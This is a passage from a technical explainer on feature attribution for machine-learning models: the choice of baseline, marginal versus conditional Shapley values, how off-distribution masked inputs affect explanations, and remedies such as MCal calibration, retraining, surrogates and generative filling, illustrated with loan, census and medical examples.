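Because the equations are known, the researchers could also calculate what each kind of explanation should look like without using the network. They took exact slopes from the equations and made three versions: the slope alone, the slope times the state, and the slope averaged along a path from the average state, as in Integrated Gradients. Each method agreed best with the version built the same way. For the two kinds of attribution, the sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching version, excluding one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, and at only 0.19 to 0.33 with the other. A method can therefore look nearly perfect or badly wrong depending on which correct answer it is checked against.

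These methods differ in their formulas as well as their baselines, so the experiment can't show how much of the disagreement comes from the baselines. Higgs and colleagues describe a comparison by Mamalakis and co-authors (2023), who changed the baseline but kept the network and method fixed. The network estimated global average temperature from a map of one year's temperatures.

- With 0°C everywhere as the baseline, the scores explained why the network predicted 15.4°C rather than 0°C. They were high across the tropics and subtropics.
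- With the average map for 1850–1880, they explained why 2022 was warmer than that period. Land and mid-latitude oceans stood out.
- With the map for 2025, they explained why 2022 was 0.3°C cooler. The scores were small everywhere.

Each of these is a reasonable question about the same prediction. The first depends on the temperature scale, since a baseline of zeros would mean absolute zero if the map were in kelvin. Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP gave almost identical results when they used the same baseline, so in this case the choice of baseline mattered far more than the choice between the two methods.

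In *OperatorSHAP*, Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026) found an even sharper contrast in neural operators, networks that take a whole field of values as input and predict another. One of their examples is Darcy flow, the movement of fluid through a porous material such as rock. The input is a map of permeability, or how easily fluid passes through each point, and the explanation shows which parts of the map influenced the prediction at one location.

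Setting a patch of the map to zero puts a solid barrier in the material, since zero permeability means that no fluid can get through. It doesn't remove information about the patch. With zeros, the credit was concentrated in the cells around the chosen location, which control whether fluid can reach it. Filling the patch with the map's average permeability instead let fluid flow everywhere, and cells across the whole map got credit.

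The two sets of scores showed almost no agreement. With 1,024 cells, the median correlation between them was −0.24 for Darcy flow and −0.02 for a second system, in which a substance spreads through a material that absorbs some of it. Sampling error is unlikely to be the main cause, because each of these explanations used 300,000 runs of the network.

Even so, both baselines did well on a common quality check, which measures how accurately the scores predict the network's output for new masked inputs. For Darcy flow, OperatorSHAP's explanations had an R² of 0.950 with zeros and 0.985 with averages. Each explanation was tested on inputs masked with its own baseline, so a high R² can show that the scores summarise those inputs well, but not that a solid barrier was the right comparison.

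Stiller and colleagues advise researchers to state the baseline with every attribution they publish, and to use an average where zero is physically impossible or would violate boundary conditions. The choice hardly matters in other systems, such as the spread of heat, where zero means no heat and the average of their heat maps is close to zero. For permeability, an average is the more realistic comparison, but it has the usual limitation that a cell of exactly average permeability gets a score of zero, even if it is right next to the location in question and all the fluid passes through it.

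## What changes when absent features are averaged over instead of fixed?

People can average the model's output over many baselines instead of using just one. They then have to decide whether the choice of baselines should depend on the features kept at their actual values.

Suppose the lender's records contain three past applicants, (3, 1, 0), (5, 1, 1) and (6, 2, 1). The first scores 13 and the other two each score 22, so the average is 19. The applicant whose score we are explaining is still (4, 2, 1), and we switch on only the job.

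One option is to take income and debt from all three records. This gives the masked inputs (3, 1, 1), (5, 1, 1) and (6, 2, 1), which score 16, 22 and 22, or 20 on average. The other option is to use only the two records that also show a permanent job, and their average score is 22.

The first method is marginal removal:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, R)],

where E means an average, x_S is the applicant's values for the features in S, and R is the other features' values in a record drawn at random. The second is conditional removal:

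v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S],

where X is a random case from the data and the bar means "given that". Many papers call the first "interventional" and the second "observational". If all the features are independent of each other, the two methods agree, because knowing that someone has a permanent job then tells us nothing about their income.

Marginal removal doesn't preserve links between kept and absent features, but it does preserve links among the absent features, because it takes all their values from the same record. Quantitative Input Influence draws each absent feature separately, so it can combine one applicant's income with another's job. With every feature off, its average for the three records is 18.4 instead of 19.

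### SHAP's chain of approximations

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with conditional removal but calculate them with marginal removal, or with something simpler still. They start from the conditional average and approximate it in two steps:

E[f(X) | X_S = x_S] ≈ E[f(x_S, R)] ≈ f(x_S, E[R]).

The first step assumes the features are independent. The second assumes the model is linear, so running it once on the average values gives the same result as running it on every record and averaging the outputs.

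| Switched on | Conditional average | After assuming independence | After also assuming linearity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19 | 19 | 18.4 |
| Job | 22 | 20 | 20 |

When the job feature is on, the second step changes nothing, because the loan formula is linear in income and debt once J is fixed. When every feature is off, the last column describes an applicant who earns 46,667, owes 13,333 and has two thirds of a permanent job. These values are the average input, so the chain ends at a single baseline, which has the problems described in the last section.

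A linear model makes the second step exact, but not the first. If permanent employees earn more, the expected income of someone with a permanent job is above average, however the model uses income. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) warn that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations even for a simple linear model. They extend Kernel SHAP to approximate the conditional average more closely.

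Some of this ambiguity remains in the software. *Causal SHAP* (2025) says that SHAP's documentation describes the marginal average as an approximation of the conditional one. TreeSHAP offers a marginal version and a "path-dependent" version, which estimates conditional averages from the number of training cases that reached each branch of a tree. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases use the marginal version by default. Two analyses that both report "TreeSHAP with default settings" may therefore have used different value functions if they ran different releases.

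### Averaging the scores from single baselines

Marginal Shapley values are exactly the average of the Shapley values from each baseline in the reference distribution. The Shapley formula only subtracts outputs, multiplies the differences by fixed weights and adds them up, so it makes no difference whether the averaging happens before or after. For the three past applicants:

| Baseline | Base value | Income | Debt | Job |
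|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0) | 13 | +2.5 | −3 | +3.5 |
| (5, 1, 1) | 22 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| (6, 2, 1) | 22 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average of the three rows** | **19** | **−2.2** | **−2** | **+1.2** |
| The average applicant as a single baseline | 18.4 | −1.9 | −2 | +1.4 |

The averaged scores add up to −3, the difference between the applicant's 16 points and the average of 19. Averaging also reduces the risk of missing a feature because the applicant's value matches the baseline. The applicant has the same debt as the third person, so debt would score zero if that person were the only baseline, but it still gets some credit from the other two comparisons.

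Averaging can hide a feature's importance, because large scores with opposite signs can cancel. Income's average of −2.2 combines one comparison in which income helped the applicant with two in which it hurt. If the records had included more people on low incomes, the average could have been close to zero, and income would have looked unimportant although it mattered in every comparison. Keeping the separate rows makes this cancellation visible.

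Expected Gradients does the same for Integrated Gradients. Its score for feature i is

φ_i = E[ (x_i − r_i) × ∂f/∂x_i (r + α(x − r)) ],

averaged over baselines r from the reference distribution and over values of α between 0 and 1. Software can estimate this by repeatedly drawing one baseline and one α, then averaging the results, without completing the whole path for any baseline. The scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baselines. For the loan model they are the same as the marginal Shapley values, because the two methods agree for each baseline separately.

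### Two features that are always equal

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a small example to show where the two camps disagree. A model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are both 0 in half the data and both 1 in the other half. The model is f = x₁, so it ignores x₂. The case to explain is (1, 1).

| Switched on | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
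|---|---|---|
| Nothing | ½ | ½ |
| Feature 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 2 | ½ | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The methods differ only in the third row. Marginal removal fixes x₂ at 1 and lets x₁ be 0 or 1 equally often, so the average output stays at ½. Under conditional removal, x₁ must be 1 when x₂ is 1, so the output is 1.

Under marginal removal, switching on feature 1 always adds ½ and switching on feature 2 never adds anything, so the scores are (½, 0). Under conditional removal, whichever feature is switched on first adds ½ and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives scores of (¼, ¼), so feature 2 gets half the credit even though changing it never changes the output.

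This doesn't contradict the Shapley axioms, which concern v and not f. Feature 2 never changes f, but it does change the conditional v.

Conditional averaging can shift credit between correlated features even when they aren't identical. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with normally distributed features that average zero. If all three are independent, marginal and conditional averaging both give scores of 1, 2 and 3. If features 2 and 3 have a correlation of ρ, the marginal scores stay the same, but the conditional scores become 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. At a correlation of 1, features 2 and 3 each get a conditional score of 2.5, even though their coefficients differ.

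### The argument for marginal removal

Janzing and colleagues think conditional removal gets causation wrong. Observing that an applicant has a permanent job is evidence about their income, but typing "permanent job" into the lender's computer is not, because the income field stays the same. They therefore distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. Because those numbers cause the output, they argue, an explanation should describe what happens when someone sets some of them and leaves the others alone. This is marginal removal, in which the others keep their ordinary distribution.

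This argument requires no knowledge of how income and jobs affect each other in the world, because it is only about the computer. It also implies that Lundberg and Lee's first approximation was correct and their definition was wrong. Janzing and colleagues wanted to discourage others from trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional average.

Sundararajan and Najmi reach a similar view through their axioms. Marginal removal keeps the dummy property, a score of zero for any feature the model never uses, because every single-baseline explanation has it and averaging preserves it. Conditional removal can break that property, and it can also lower a feature's score when raising the feature raises the output. In their example, f = 100x + y, and three cases are equally common: (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The conditional score for y is +16.1 at (1, 0) and −7.9 at (1, 1), so raising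 y from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 but lowers y's score by 24. This happens because y is 0 only when x is 1, so learning that y is 0 reveals that the output will be high. The score makes sense as evidence about the output, but a reader could easily conclude that the model penalises y.

They also tested conditional removal on data from 442 diabetes patients, using a linear model to predict how far the disease had progressed after a year. They trained the model with Lasso, which gave nonzero coefficients to only three of the ten features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. The other seven had no effect on any prediction, but conditional removal still gave them credit. Baseline Shapley gave them zero.

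Besides correlation, the way the averages are calculated can also give credit to features the model ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi calculated each conditional average from the training patients who exactly matched the patient whose prediction was being explained on the features that were switched on. When measurements are precise, that patient may be the only match. The first feature switched on then accounts for the whole gap between the average output and the patient's prediction, and the rest add nothing. Averaging over all orders therefore gives every feature the same score. If a patient's prediction were 50 points above average, each of the ten features would get 5 points, including the seven that the model ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi found that adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all the scores identical.

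Matching patients approximately instead of exactly reduces this problem. But when values in the diabetes study were counted as equal if they were within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of each other, the scores depended on the threshold, and there was no clear way to choose one. The study is therefore good evidence against this simple way of estimating conditional averages, but it doesn't show how much credit the seven unused features would have received from a perfect estimate. The equal-features example is better evidence on that point because its conditional averages are exact.

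Marginal removal can also give scores that look unfair. Suppose f = x₁ + x₂, where the features are independent and each is either 1 or 2. x₁ is 2 in 10% of cases, and x₂ is 2 in 90%. At (2, 2), the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, although the model treats the features alike. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues think the difference is reasonable, because an unusual value explains more of the difference from the average than a common one does. This seems right if the reader knows that the scores are relative to the average.

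### The argument for conditional removal

Supporters of conditional removal argue that marginal removal can produce masked inputs that combine a permanent employee's job with an income that no permanent employee has. The model's output for such an input may be meaningless, because the training data contained nothing like it. Conditional removal avoids this by using only combinations that occur in the data.

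Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, add an argument about what it means for a model to "use" a feature. In the equal-features example, x₁ and x₂ are always equal, so the models f = x₁ and f = 101x₁ − 100x₂ give the same output for every real case. Conditional removal gives both models the same explanation, (¼, ¼). Marginal removal gives (½, 0) for the first and (50.5, −50) for the second. The second model's large scores come from masked inputs that never occur in real cases, such as (1, 0), where it outputs 101.

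Whenever features depend on each other exactly, a developer can rewrite a model this way without changing its behaviour on real data. Frye and colleagues conclude that the formula inside the model can be misleading. Someone who prefers marginal removal could answer that the two models are different, and that the difference would matter if the inputs stopped being equal, for example because one sensor broke.

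The disagreement matters for sensitive features such as sex. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new version made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data, but under marginal removal the score for sex fell to zero. Conditional removal gave similar explanations for both versions. If other features together reveal a person's sex, a model can treat men and women differently without using the sex column, and a marginal explanation will not show this.

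Sundararajan and Najmi draw the opposite lesson about fairness. If a lender deliberately leaves a sensitive feature out of a model, conditional removal may still give that feature a large score, and an auditor may wrongly conclude that the model uses it. Both concerns are justified. A nonzero conditional score shows that the feature carries information about the model's output, which is a good reason to look for a proxy. But it can't show whether the proxy is there for a legitimate reason. A zero marginal score also doesn't show that the groups receive equal treatment.

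The word "information" has a precise meaning for a model that predicts probabilities perfectly. The conditional v(S) is then the true probability of the outcome given only the features in S, so its Shapley values describe how much each feature's value changes the best available prediction. Frye and colleagues checked a version of this on survey data about drug use. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict from ten yes/no answers whether people had taken LSD. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the answers and calculated how much accuracy each answer added on average. The results agreed with the original forest's conditional scores, averaged over the dataset, and differed from its marginal ones.

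### Which removal methods agree with a probability distribution?

Covert and colleagues use this idea to test removal methods. They treat v(S) as a prediction made by someone who knows only the features in S, and check whether the predictions for different sets are consistent with each other under the laws of probability.

In the lender's records, two thirds of people have permanent jobs. The prediction for someone about whom nothing is known should therefore equal two thirds of the prediction for a permanent employee plus one third of the prediction for anyone else. Both conditional and marginal removal give 19 when nothing is known. Under conditional removal, the predictions for the two groups are 22 and 13, and their weighted average is also 19. Under marginal removal, they are 20 and 15.3, which average to 18.4, so the predictions are inconsistent.

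Covert and colleagues prove that for any given distribution of the data, only one removal method passes the test, and that is conditional removal with that distribution. Other methods can pass only by assuming a different distribution, or under extra conditions:

| How absent features are handled | Examples | Distribution it agrees with |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional average | SHAP as first defined | The real one |
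| A separate model for each set of features, or one model trained to handle missing features | Shapley regression values | The real one, if the models are optimal |
| Marginal average | Kernel SHAP | The real one, if the features are independent |
| Each feature drawn separately from its own values | Quantitative Input Influence | One with the same values for each feature but no links between features |
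| Every value in a feature's range equally likely | Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 method | One with uniform, independent features |
| Fixed values, such as zeros | Occlusion, RISE, LIME for images | One in which every case has those values |
| Averages based on the branches of a tree | Path-dependent TreeSHAP | None |
| Blurring, or LIME's sampling for tables | LIME for tables | None; the stand-in depends on the value that was supposed to be removed |

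The row for fixed values shows how little the test requires. A method with an all-zero baseline passes under the assumption that everybody has no income, no debt and no permanent job. Sundararajan and Najmi similarly observe that, for any chosen baseline, some distribution brings conditional scores arbitrarily close to the baseline scores. One such distribution has independent features that almost always take their baseline values and very rarely take those of the explained input. Agreement with some distribution is therefore little reason to favour a method unless the distribution is realistic.

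The test also assumes that v(S) should be a prediction from partial knowledge. Janzing and colleagues want v(S) to describe what happens when someone sets certain inputs, so for them the contradiction between 18.4 and 19 isn't an error. Covert and colleagues accept that other methods may be better for a user who wants to know how the model calculates its predictions.

How much the results differ depends on the data. Covert and colleagues compared removal methods on a model of census incomes with 12 features, using explanations for 256 people. They used explanations from separate models, one trained on each subset of the features, as the standard. Fixed default values and uniform sampling gave very different explanations from the other methods. Marginal removal was usually further from the standard than their best conditional estimate, but sometimes came about as close. On this dataset, switching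 from a fixed baseline to an average over real people changed the explanations more than switching between marginal and conditional averages did.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the choice of method should depend on whether the user wants to understand the model or the data. They call marginal removal "true to the model" and conditional removal "true to the data", and they tested each on a task that should suit it.

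The first task used loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. The researchers trained a model to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional scores. They then set up to ten features to their average values, starting at the top of each ranking, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was nearly guaranteed, because they measured risk as the log odds of default and the model was linear in the log odds. In a linear model, a feature's marginal score is its coefficient times its distance from its average, which is exactly how much the output changes when the feature is set to its average. The experiment does confirm that conditional scores can direct applicants to features that have little effect on the model's output.

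For the second task, they used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. They simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. A Lasso model tends to give weight to only one gene in a correlated group, and it can be the wrong one. Conditional removal spreads the credit across the group, and its ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking did.

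However, marginal scores also recovered more of the genes for an Elastic Net model than for the Lasso model. Elastic Net is a form of regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features. Fitting it took seconds, while estimating the conditional scores took six hours on a laptop. A scientist who wants to spread credit over correlated features may therefore do better to change the model than the explanation.

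In a third example, with data on 25,535 people, a linear model of the risk of dying within five years used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index (BMI). Chen, Janizek and colleagues then added BMI to the list of features to be explained, keeping the model and the people the same. In the conditional explanation, BMI received credit and the other features' scores became smaller.

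Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, consider this a serious fault. Suppose A and B are independent, each 0 or 1 half the time, and the model is f = A × B. At (1, 1), each gets a score of 3/8. If we add a third column, C, that copies B, conditional removal gives 5/12 to A and 1/6 each to B and C. B's score falls by more than half, and A's rises although nothing about A has changed. The total for B and C, 1/3, also differs from what B had alone. If B is a sensitive feature and C looks harmless, two audits of the same model could reach different figures depending on whether the auditors listed C.

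Marginal removal would leave A and B at 3/8 and give C zero, but Kumar and colleagues object that it relies on the model's behaviour on inputs unlike its training data. They call the choice a "catch-22" and advise against using Shapley values to measure feature importance except in narrow settings where the scores have a clear meaning. Chen and colleagues reply in their survey that ordinary regression has the same difficulty, since very different coefficients can give equally accurate predictions when features are correlated.

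### Attempts to settle the dispute

Researchers still recommend opposite methods. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, calls the conditional approach fundamentally unsound from a causal point of view and prefers the marginal one. *shapr* (2025), a paper on a software package for conditional Shapley values, calls marginal values misleading when features depend strongly on each other. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) finds a new form of the unused-feature problem in models that predict how long patients survive. Under conditional removal, a feature with no influence can seem to have an effect that changes over time, because it is correlated with one whose effect does change.

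Some proposals add knowledge about how the features are related. *RelShap* (2026) deals with data in which one feature determines another but not the reverse, as a town determines its country. When the model is a weighted sum of the two features, its method moves half of the determined feature's marginal credit to the feature that determines it. The determined feature keeps the other half because learning its value before the other feature's still changes the expected output.

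Another approach, asymmetric Shapley values, averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. In the equal-features example, if feature 1 causes feature 2, feature 1 gets ½ and feature 2 gets 0. If feature 2 is the cause, it gets ½ and feature 1 gets 0, even though the model uses only feature 1. The method therefore requires the causal direction, which is usually unknown.

*cc-Shapley* (2026) also uses causal knowledge, but to learn about the outcome rather than a particular model. It warns that scores based only on observed data can contain false associations. In its example, of two people with the same blood glucose reading, the one who has eaten less carbohydrate is more likely to have trouble regulating glucose, so carbohydrates can look protective. To avoid this, it calculates what would happen if the other features were set to their values instead of observed. This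 doesn't work when the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, because the method then gives every feature a score of zero.

Other authors choose between marginal and conditional removal according to their purpose, and report the choice. Sarpong and Commey describe the value function as often the most consequential decision in a Shapley explanation. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) uses marginal removal by default and checks how conditional removal changes the results. Running both is more work, but it can distinguish features that marginal removal alone would score the same. In the equal-features example, an unused feature with an informative twin scores 0 under marginal removal and ¼ under conditional removal. An unused feature that is unrelated to everything else scores 0 under both.

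## What happens when switched-off inputs look unlike the training data?

Mixing one person's values with another's can produce a person who couldn't exist. In the census data that *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) uses, a masked input may combine "never married" from the person whose prediction we are explaining with "husband" from someone else. Fixed baselines have the same problem. To explain the loan score with the all-zero baseline, we need the model's output for a permanent employee with no income. The loan formula returns 10, but a neural network trained on past applications would probably have had no such person in its training data.

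Researchers call inputs unlike the training data "off-distribution". Suppose the lender trains a network twice, and both versions give every real applicant the same score as the formula. For permanent employees with no income, however, the first version follows the formula and the second gives 6 points more. The Shapley values for income, debt and job are then 10, −6 and 2 for the first version and 7, −6 and 5 for the second, so three points have moved from income to job. A developer can also make a model's explanations misleading by shaping its behaviour on implausible inputs.

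### Outliers that the explanation creates

To test explanations against a known answer, Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 rows of 20 numbers. In 99% of the rows, the numbers were either all close to 0 or all close to 1. In the other 1%, the first five numbers were close to one of these values and the remaining fifteen were close to the other. A detector made of decision trees identified these outliers with 100% accuracy. The first five numbers make such a row unusual, so they should get the five largest scores. Marginal removal got this wrong in a quarter of the explanations when the data had little noise and in two thirds when it had the most. Conditional removal made far fewer errors.

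The errors arose because marginal removal produced new outliers. Suppose a row has 0s in the first five places and 1s in the rest, and we keep only features 6 to 10 and fill in the others from a random row. About half the time, that random row consists of 0s. The masked input then has five 1s among fifteen 0s, and the detector tends to flag it, although features 6 to 10 were not unusual in the original row. The flag is correct, because the mixture is strange, but it is no longer evidence about the row we wanted to explain.

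In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) accept that the scores correctly describe how the model's output changes when features are replaced. But they object that people expect a score to reflect what the model learned from data. On inputs unlike anything in training, the output depends much more on the random numbers that set the network's starting weights, and on settings that the developer chose for other reasons. They give the example of a classifier trained on single words from a dictionary of positive and negative terms. To explain its output for a word, we might replace that word with a placeholder. Every score then depends on the output for the placeholder, which never occurred in training.

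### Missingness bias in image classifiers

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) uses the term missingness bias for the systematic shift in predictions caused by the stand-in for a missing feature rather than by the loss of the feature's information. Jain, Salman and colleagues measured it on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with two classifiers of similar size. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and processes them as a set. To remove patches of 16 × 16 pixels, they blacked them out for ResNet-50 and left them out altogether for ViT-S.

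When Jain and colleagues blacked out a random half of each picture in the dataset, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. A picture covered in black squares looks a bit like a crossword. ResNet-50 labelled one photograph of a flatworm a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches they blacked out. Even when the researchers started with the least important patches, the new labels had little to do with the original ones once a quarter of the picture was black.

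Other fillers didn't solve the problem. The dataset's average colour, a random colour for each picture and a random colour for each pixel all gave results close to those for black. Blurring reduced the bias, but Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell what was in a completely blurred picture, so blurring also removes less information.

LIME's explanations of ResNet-50 suffered as a result. When Jain and colleagues explained the same predictions using eight different filler colours, the top-ranked patches for different colours overlapped barely more than randomly chosen patches would. Covering LIME's top patches also changed the predictions no faster than covering random ones. This second result doesn't necessarily mean that LIME ranked the patches badly, because covering patches can't distinguish a good ranking from a poor one if black squares change the prediction wherever they are.

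A convolutional network needs a complete rectangle of pixels, so switched-off pixels have to be replaced with something. A vision transformer turns each patch of the image into a token, a list of numbers that also records the patch's position. The layers that follow can handle any number of tokens, so a patch can be removed by deleting its token, without leaving a black square. The vision transformer ViT-S usually kept its original prediction even with large parts of the picture missing. When the label did change, the new one tended to be related to the original, as in a change from flatworm to sea slug.

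Part of this advantage comes from the transformer itself, because blacking out patches also affected ViT-S much less than ResNet-50. Deleting the patches reduced the bias further. It also left no filler colour to influence LIME's explanations of ViT-S, so their consistency isn't evidence that they were right.

An incomplete set of patches is still unlike the complete pictures in the training data. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) therefore recommends training the transformer with randomly hidden patches, either from the start or in a later round. Jain and colleagues found that this made little difference to ViT-S, but later results on medical data suggest that transformers can't always handle missing patches without such training.

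### Correcting the outputs

A much cheaper remedy appeared in March 2026. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the model as it is and adjust only its raw scores for the classes. Their method, MCal, replaces the list of raw scores s with

Ws + b,

where W is a table of m × m numbers, b is a list of m numbers, and m is the number of classes. For a brain-scan classifier with four classes, that makes 20 numbers.

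To choose W and b, MCal hides random features in a set of examples and runs the model on these masked versions. It then fits W and b so that the corrected prediction for each masked example matches the model's prediction for the complete one. Any local optimum of this fitting problem is also a global one, and each run took at most five seconds in a test of different dataset sizes. Because the bias changes with the amount hidden, Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each level of masking, such as 10% or 20%, and using the one closest to the input's level.

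They measure missingness bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class with and without masking:

bias = Σ q_c ln(q_c / p_c), summed over the classes c,

where p_c is the share of complete inputs that the model assigns to class c, and q_c is the share of masked inputs. The result is zero if the shares are equal. In a two-class problem, a shift from 50–50 to 74–26 gives about 0.12, and a shift to 56–44 gives about 0.007.

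The tests covered eight medical datasets and three kinds of model. ViT-B16, a vision transformer, classified the images, with black patches as the filler. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model, answered exam questions, with a placeholder word as the filler. XGBoost, a decision-tree method, classified the tabular data, with column averages as the filler.

| Dataset | Original model | With MCal | Retrained on masked inputs | Model's own way of handling gaps |
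|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 0.118 | 0.0074 | 0.0007 | 0.140 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 0.170 | 0.0088 | 0.027 | 0.150 |
| Breast tissue images (BreakHis) | 0.187 | 0.0043 | 0.022 | 0.154 |
| Exam questions (MedQA) | 0.161 | 0.0009 | 0.170 | 0.027 |
| Exam questions (MedMCQA) | 0.189 | 0.0090 | 0.152 | 0.140 |
| Patient records (PhysioNet) | 0.117 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.081 |
| Breast cancer table | 0.102 | 0.00002 | 0.0057 | 0.213 |
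| Fetal heart monitoring (CTG) | 0.106 | 0.0034 | 0.0066 | 0.285 |

MCal reduced the bias at least 15-fold on every dataset and, except on the brain scans, did better than retraining. The last column shows the results when the transformers ignored the missing parts and XGBoost used its built-in handling of missing values. Ignoring the missing parts, which is essentially Jain and colleagues' remedy, reduced the bias only slightly on two of the three image datasets and increased it on the brain scans. XGBoost's built-in handling at least doubled the bias on two of the tabular datasets.

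The comparison with retraining favours MCal somewhat, because MCal had a separate correction for each level of masking, while one retrained model had to handle them all. With a single correction, MCal usually did worse than retraining. The measure also covers only the overall shares of the classes, so a model could score zero and still get many individual masked scans wrong. Fitting W and b this way also comes very close to optimising the measure directly, because it makes the average predicted probabilities for masked examples equal the class shares for complete ones, at least on the examples used for fitting.

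Some more direct evidence comes from the brain scans. Sridhar and colleagues kept only the patches that LIME or SHAP ranked highest and recorded how much of the model's confidence remained. More remained with MCal than without it, and accuracy with MCal was about the same or better at every level of masking, including no masking.

An explanation made with MCal describes the original model together with its correction. If different levels have separate corrections, switching on one more patch may also change which correction applies, and the patch's score then includes the effect of that change. MCal needs access to the raw scores, which some commercial models don't provide, and it can overfit when there are many classes. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* proposes a related method, ReCalX, for a slightly different fault, which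 is that models assign systematically unreliable probabilities to masked inputs.

### Training a model to accept gaps

Hase and colleagues prefer to include masked inputs in the training data. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words or word pieces, chosen at random. Over six text-classification datasets, this lowered accuracy on complete texts by 0.7 percentage points on average but raised accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points. The choice of filler then made almost no difference.

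Retraining helped ResNet-50 too. When Jain and colleagues trained it with half of the patches blacked out, masking changed far fewer of its predictions, and LIME's rankings became distinguishable from random ones. But training a ResNet-50 took them about 20 hours on four processors, and this remedy doesn't help anyone who wants to explain a model they can't retrain.

The explanation also describes the retrained model, which is fine only if the lender uses that model, rather than the old one, to make its decisions. Hase and colleagues add that their training isn't guaranteed to stop the random starting weights from influencing the scores.

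Another option is to keep the original model for decisions and train a second one, called a surrogate, for the explanations. Frye and colleagues' surrogate works as follows:

1. Take a complete input x and record the original model's output f(x).
2. Hide a random set of features by replacing them with −1, a value that never occurs in the data.
3. Train the surrogate to predict f(x) from the features that are left, with a penalty equal to the squared error.

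Many complete inputs share the same visible features but have different outputs, and predicting the average of those outputs gives the smallest squared error. A perfect surrogate would therefore return the v(S) of conditional removal, and its scores would explain what the visible features reveal about the original model's output. Any errors in the surrogate also affect the scores. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, object that a surrogate is even harder to train than the original model, because it has to handle every combination of missing features, and that each new model needs its own surrogate.

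### Filling the gaps with realistic values

A generative model can fill in the missing features so that the original model receives a complete input. Frye and colleagues train one network to compress complete inputs into a few numbers, another to turn those numbers back into inputs, and a third to estimate the compressed numbers from the visible features alone. To calculate v(S), they sample from the third network's estimate, turn the samples into complete inputs, run the original model on each and average the outputs.

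The same generator can serve every model trained on the same data, and all the outputs come from the original model. As with the surrogate, the scores approximate conditional removal. Frye and colleagues compared the approaches by how well v(S) predicted the output for the complete input:

| Dataset | Marginal removal | Generative filling | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
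| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

The figures are mean squared errors. They can't reach zero because the visible features don't fully determine the output. For the drug data, the best possible value was 0.0436, and the surrogate came very close to it. The surrogate also needed about a tenth as many model runs as generative filling to produce equally precise scores. Marginal removal serves a different purpose, so its larger errors are expected.

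For text, generative filling has done poorly so far. Hase and colleagues used BERT to propose replacement words and averaged over them. Accuracy was regularly more than 10 points lower than with the best simple filler, and the method was so slow that they left it out of their training experiments.

### Discarding implausible mixtures

Taufiq and colleagues start from marginal removal and throw away the masked inputs that fall outside a plausible region Z. Where setting some features leaves the others' distribution unchanged, their value function is

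v(S) = E[ f(x_S, R) | (x_S, R) is in Z ].

In the loan example, switching on only the job gives three masked inputs, which score 16, 22 and 22. The first is a permanent employee who earns 30,000. If Z excludes permanent employees who earn less than 35,000, v(S) rises from 20 to 22. This matches the conditional average here, but the method doesn't require records that match the applicant. For example, when only income is switched on, it can still use all three masked inputs if they are plausible, even though none of the three past applicants earns exactly 40,000.

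Someone has to decide which inputs count as plausible. Taufiq and colleagues suggest including every input whose density is above a chosen threshold, or the smallest region that contains a chosen share of the data. Another option is to train a classifier to distinguish real rows from rows with altered values. Once the region is set, the calculation takes about as much computation as marginal removal.

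With a very large region, the method becomes marginal removal again and depends on inputs unlike the training data, while a very small region can give credit to features the model never uses. In the earlier example, where two features are always equal and the model uses only the first, a region that contains only the real cases gives each feature ¼, as conditional removal does.

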